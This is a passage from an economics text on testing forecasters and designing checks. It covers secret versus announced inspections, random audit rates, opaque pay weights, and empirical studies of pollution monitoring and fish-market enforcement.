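Before a coin is flipped 100 times, a Bayesian who considers every bias equally likely gives each number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. An expert who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time gives each number from 61 to 79 a higher probability than that, and the number of heads falls in that range 96% of the time.

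An ignorant forecaster must name a single bias, perhaps at random. Whichever bias it names, its forecast beats the Bayesian on at most 21 of the 101 possible counts. If the coin's bias were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, all counts would be equally likely, so no strategy could pass more than 21% of the time. Every strategy therefore passes at most 21% of the time on at least one coin. With 10,000 flips, this limit falls to about 3%, while an expert forecasting a fair coin passes 99.7% of the time.

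Excluding one sequence no longer works, because no coin with a fixed bias produces such a forecast. The Bayesian's forecast isn't allowed either. After nine heads in nine flips, the Bayesian, who started at one half, expects another head with probability 10/11, whereas a coin with a fixed bias has the same probability every time. Pomatto generalizes this by proving that a set of theories is testable if and only if some way of spreading belief over it gives an average forecast that is far from every theory in the set. The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

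So not every restriction on the allowed theories works. If the tester also allowed every mixture of coins, the Bayesian's forecast would be an allowed theory, and no test with finite data would work. It is also not enough to exclude theories that give the first outcome a probability between 25% and 75% if the tester allows any forecast of later outcomes.

Earlier papers gave particular versions of this solution. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) require the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian testing*, Stewart (2011) compares the forecaster with the tester's own beliefs, but this test rejects true experts for a small set of processes. In Pomatto's version, the tester need not hold the Bayesian's beliefs, which serve only as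 a benchmark. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given rate of failure among experts, some likelihood ratio test minimizes the chance of passing that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee.

That guarantee concerns the forecaster's worst case, and Pomatto's argument that ignorant forecasters will stay away assumes that they judge each strategy by the theory under which it does worst. A bolder forecaster may rely on common knowledge instead. If most coins are nearly fair, a forecaster who always announces 50% will usually pass without any special knowledge. The tester could make this harder by giving the imaginary Bayesian the same common knowledge, but a true expert on a fair coin would then need many more flips to beat the benchmark.

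## Should the monitor keep the test secret or random?

In the tests so far, the agent usually knew the rule, and chance made the result uncertain. A monitor can also add uncertainty by hiding when it checks, which tasks it checks, or how it scores the results. A tax office may hide the timing of its audits, and a ranking agency may hide the weights in its formula. The labelling company hides which tasks it checks by making golden questions look like ordinary ones.

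### How often to check

Suppose an agent gains 10 by deviating and pays a penalty of 40 if a check catches it. Deviating doesn't pay if

chance of a check × penalty ≥ gain from deviating

so a 25% chance of a check is enough. This works only if the agent can't tell which periods or tasks the monitor will check. Otherwise the chance is 100% for some and zero for the rest, and the agent deviates on the rest.

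Real checks make errors. In the nuclear plant example, testing the sum of material balances detects a diversion with probability 0.64 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. Diverting material therefore raises the chance that a check leads to a penalty by only 0.59, and the monitor has to check 42% of the time.

Errors also make it costly to replace frequent checks with rarer checks and a larger penalty. Checking a tenth as often with a penalty of 400 deters the agent equally well and costs an honest agent the same on average, but it raises the variance of the honest agent's losses from about 33 to about 340. A risk-averse agent would need extra pay to accept this.

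### A monitor that would rather not check

Suppose each check reduces the monitor's payoff by 2, each undetected deviation reduces it by 20, and a check that finds a deviation prevents that harm. For simplicity, assume checks are always accurate. The first number in each cell is the monitor's payoff and the second is the agent's.

| | Agent complies | Agent deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks | −2, 0 | −2, −30 |
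| Monitor doesn't check | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the monitor always checks, the agent complies, and the monitor would then rather save the expense. If the monitor never checks, the agent deviates, and the monitor would rather check. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The agent randomizes only if complying and deviating are equally good for it, which requires a 25% chance of a check. The monitor randomizes only if the 2 it spends on a check equals the average harm from not checking, which requires the agent to deviate 10% of the time.

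How often the monitor checks therefore depends on the agent's payoffs, while how often the agent deviates depends on the monitor's payoffs. If the penalty doubles, the monitor checks half as often and the agent deviates as often as before. Halving the resources each check takes does reduce deviation, by half, while the monitor keeps checking at the same rate.

A monitor does better if it can bind itself to a checking rate. In the equilibrium above, the monitor loses 2 on average. If it instead commits to checking slightly more than 25% of the time, the agent always complies, and the monitor loses only about 0.5, all of it from running the checks.

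How the monitor randomises its checks also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a game by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the agent can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the agent acts legally as long as some visits remain. After the last visit, the agent knows it is safe. A company that promises exactly one check a week and does it on Tuesday has the same problem from Wednesday to Friday. It could avoid this by deciding at random each day whether to check, independently of past checks, but then some weeks would have no check and others several.

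### When announcing the checks works better

Random checks deter nobody if the monitor spreads them too thinly. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers as an analogy for school exams. Suppose a road has ten stretches, the police can patrol two of them, and a driver gains $10 by speeding on any one stretch. If the fine is $100 and the patrols are hidden, speeding costs $20 per stretch on average, so drivers slow down everywhere. If the fine is $40, speeding costs only $8 on average, so they speed everywhere. The police would then do better to announce where the patrols are, because drivers would at least slow down on those two stretches.

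Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated when the people facing them find the desired action difficult. For students who find learning difficult, this means announcing exactly what the exam will cover. If the exam could cover anything, the chance that a given topic comes up might be too small to make studying it worthwhile. Students who learn easily would study the whole syllabus if the exam topics were secret, but only the announced topics if they were public.

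The monitor can also combine the two approaches. If the police announce that they will patrol only seven named stretches but keep secret which two they will choose, each named stretch has a 29% chance of a patrol. Speeding there costs $11.43 on average, so drivers slow down on seven stretches instead of two. A labelling company with too few golden questions for ten topics could likewise name seven topics and hide the questions within them, but it would have to accept careless work on the other three.

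Police can also concentrate their effort at certain times. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

### Hiding the weights

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the argument for secrecy to Bentham, who wrote in 1830 that candidates would study a whole subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. The paper's own model concerns the weights in a performance measure. A worker divides effort between two tasks, such as checking facts and spotting harmful content. The company needs both, but the worker finds one easier, and only the worker knows which.

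As in the earlier two-task example, pay has to reflect how hard each task is, but here the company doesn't know which one a given worker finds harder. It could offer two contracts, each paying more for a different task, but the worker would choose the one that pays more for the easier task and neglect the harder one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

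A coin toss can lead a risk-averse worker to work on both tasks. The company announces two linear pay formulas, each with a higher weight on a different task, and says that a coin toss will decide which one applies. A risk-averse worker who did only fact-checking would lose a lot if the toss favoured the other task. Working on both protects against this, and the protection is worth more when the weights are more unequal or the worker is more risk-averse.

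For example, suppose one task is 20% more burdensome than the other, the worker's risk aversion is 2, and the company pays one unit per unit of measured output on a single task chosen by coin toss. The paper's formulas then give efforts of 0.26 on the easier task and 0.17 on the harder one. An announced contract with equal weights and the same total disutility of effort gives 0.45 on the easier task and zero on the harder one.

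The coin toss exposes the worker to more risk. If the measurement errors are independent and each has a variance of 0.02, the risk premium is 0.022 with the coin toss and 0.008 with equal announced weights. Only 0.002 of the 0.022 comes from the toss itself, because the worker has hedged against it. The rest arises because pay depends on one noisy measurement instead of two, whose errors would partly cancel.

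Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the company values balance between the two efforts. If it gives the smaller effort three times the weight of the larger, it keeps 0.063 under the coin toss after paying the worker. No announced linear contract or menu would leave it more than about 0.049.

Announced weights do better in several cases that Ederer and colleagues identify. If the company knows which task the worker finds easier, it can set the right rates openly. If the worker is hardly risk-averse, the coin toss doesn't lead them to hedge. If the company cares too little about balance, it has no reason to pay for it. The coin toss beats all announced linear contracts when the worker only slightly prefers one task, when the worker is very risk-averse and measurement is precise, or when the two measurement errors are small or highly correlated.

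The model allows only contracts that are linear once the formula is known. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated announced contract could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, but they argue that the coin toss is easier to understand.

Random weights also don't stop an agent from inflating a measurement. Ederer and colleagues describe how some law schools responded to the published formula of an influential U.S. News ranking by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Uncertain weights might persuade a school to pay attention to more indicators, but it would still gain from make-work jobs as long as employment had any weight.

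### Air quality on unwatched days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) provides the clearest evidence on predictable timing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particle pollution. Many of these run only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 such sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

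Around sites that measured one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It dropped only on the day of the measurement, and the other five days did not differ significantly from one another. Around sites that measured every day, pollution did not differ on those same dates. When a one-day-in-six site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the dates that used to be monitored. A natural six-day cycle can't easily explain these results.

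The gap was larger than average when the result mattered most. It exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's fine-particle reading was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Zou found no gap in counties far below the limit. If ground-level particles fell by the same proportion as the satellite measure, a county with 16 micrograms on unmonitored days would record just under 15 on a monitored day.

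Local governments seem to have helped. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't be the whole explanation. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and so can shift production between days.

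More frequent monitoring reduced the problem even though the schedule stayed public. Around sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still found a response at those far from any monitor that ran daily. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured one day in six and $41,000 if it measured daily. The EPA could also choose the days at random, but the filters need fieldwork and laboratory analysis, which are harder to organise at short notice.

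### Fish vendors who learned the schedule

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, each September. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the government to randomly assign fish markets to inspections on predictable or unpredictable schedules and at high or low frequency. They then sent trained shoppers to try to buy hake, so their measure of illegal sales didn't depend on what the inspectors saw.

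Inspections on a predictable schedule lost their effect over time as vendors moved sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections also reduced sales less than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's explanation is that vendors watch the inspectors at each visit, learn where they don't look, and can hide the fish there.

Suppose an agent learns to escape the penalty half the time by taking a precaution that costs 1. With the payoffs used earlier, the checking rate needed to deter it rises from 25% to 45%. Checks can teach the agent how to hide, so adding more helps only if they raise its risk of being penalized by more than that learning lowers it.

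An earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that vendors hid hake about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable inspections as under any of the other arrangements. In markets with predictable visits, the share of vendors selling frozen fish, another way around the ban, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

Surprise makes less difference if the agent can't change its behaviour quickly. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a study protocol, describes a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital inspections were no better at detecting quality problems than announced ones. This may be because hospitals can't fix staffing or record-keeping in the weeks before an announced visit. But the threat of surprise visits could also have kept hospitals ready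 all year, leaving inspectors with fewer problems to find. The trial didn't examine whether unannounced visits changed hospitals' safety culture, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Checks that never happen

The monitor is more tempted to skip checks on a compliant agent when the checks are secret, because an outsider can't easily tell whether they took place.

Agents may eventually notice that checks are rarer than they believed. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model a vendor who estimates the chance of an inspection from a prior belief and the share of past days with a visit. Suppose an agent first puts the chance at 30%, as firmly as if it had seen six checks in twenty periods. If it sees only one check in the next ten periods, its estimate falls to seven in thirty, or 23%. That is below the 25% needed for deterrence, so the agent starts to deviate.

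The temptation is weaker for golden questions because most of the cost comes before the worker starts. Once an expert has supplied the answers and the company has placed the questions, scoring the worker's responses costs almost nothing.

The monitor also needs to control whether the checks happen. US local governments run many of the pollution monitors used to evaluate them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the local government had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found groups with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Random dates wouldn't prevent this, because a local government that knows the date can still switch the monitor off. The EPA could treat missing readings as bad ones, but it would then also penalise local governments whose monitors had really broken down.

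### What the monitor can publish

A secret rule is hard to contest because a worker who doesn't know the pass mark can't show that the company applied it wrongly. The company could also raise the mark after seeing the results to avoid paying the bonus. Workers who suspect this will expect less from the bonus and put in less effort.

Hiding the pass mark also weakens the test. In the earlier example with 100 observations, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the worker's uncertainty about the mark is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the chance of passing depends on effort exactly as it would with a known mark and 50 observations. With a bonus of 2 and an intended effort of 1, hiding the mark raises false failures from 2.1% to 3.1%. Workers aim just above a public mark, but the company has already allowed for this when setting it.

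The company can therefore publish the statistic, the pass mark, the payment and the overall rate of checks. Publishing the rate helps if workers would otherwise underestimate it. Visible inspectors can also correct low estimates, but *Visible or Covert?* (2026) notes that passengers can spot uniformed ticket inspectors and avoid them. A published rate doesn't have this drawback, as long as people believe it. If the company uses random weights, it can publish the possible formulas and their odds, and hide only the result of the draw until the work is finished.

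A monitor usually has to hide when and what it will check until the agent can no longer respond. The exceptions are when the monitor checks everything, when the agent can't adjust in time, and when the monitor has so few checks that it does better to concentrate them openly.

The company can keep its checks secret before the work and still account for them afterwards. It can draw its list of checks in advance, leave a sealed copy with a third party and open it once the work is done. Workers can then verify that the company made the promised number of checks and didn't choose them after seeing the answers. But if it shows them which questions were golden, it can't safely use those questions again. It therefore has to either pay experts for new ones or keep the old ones hidden and let an independent reviewer handle complaints.
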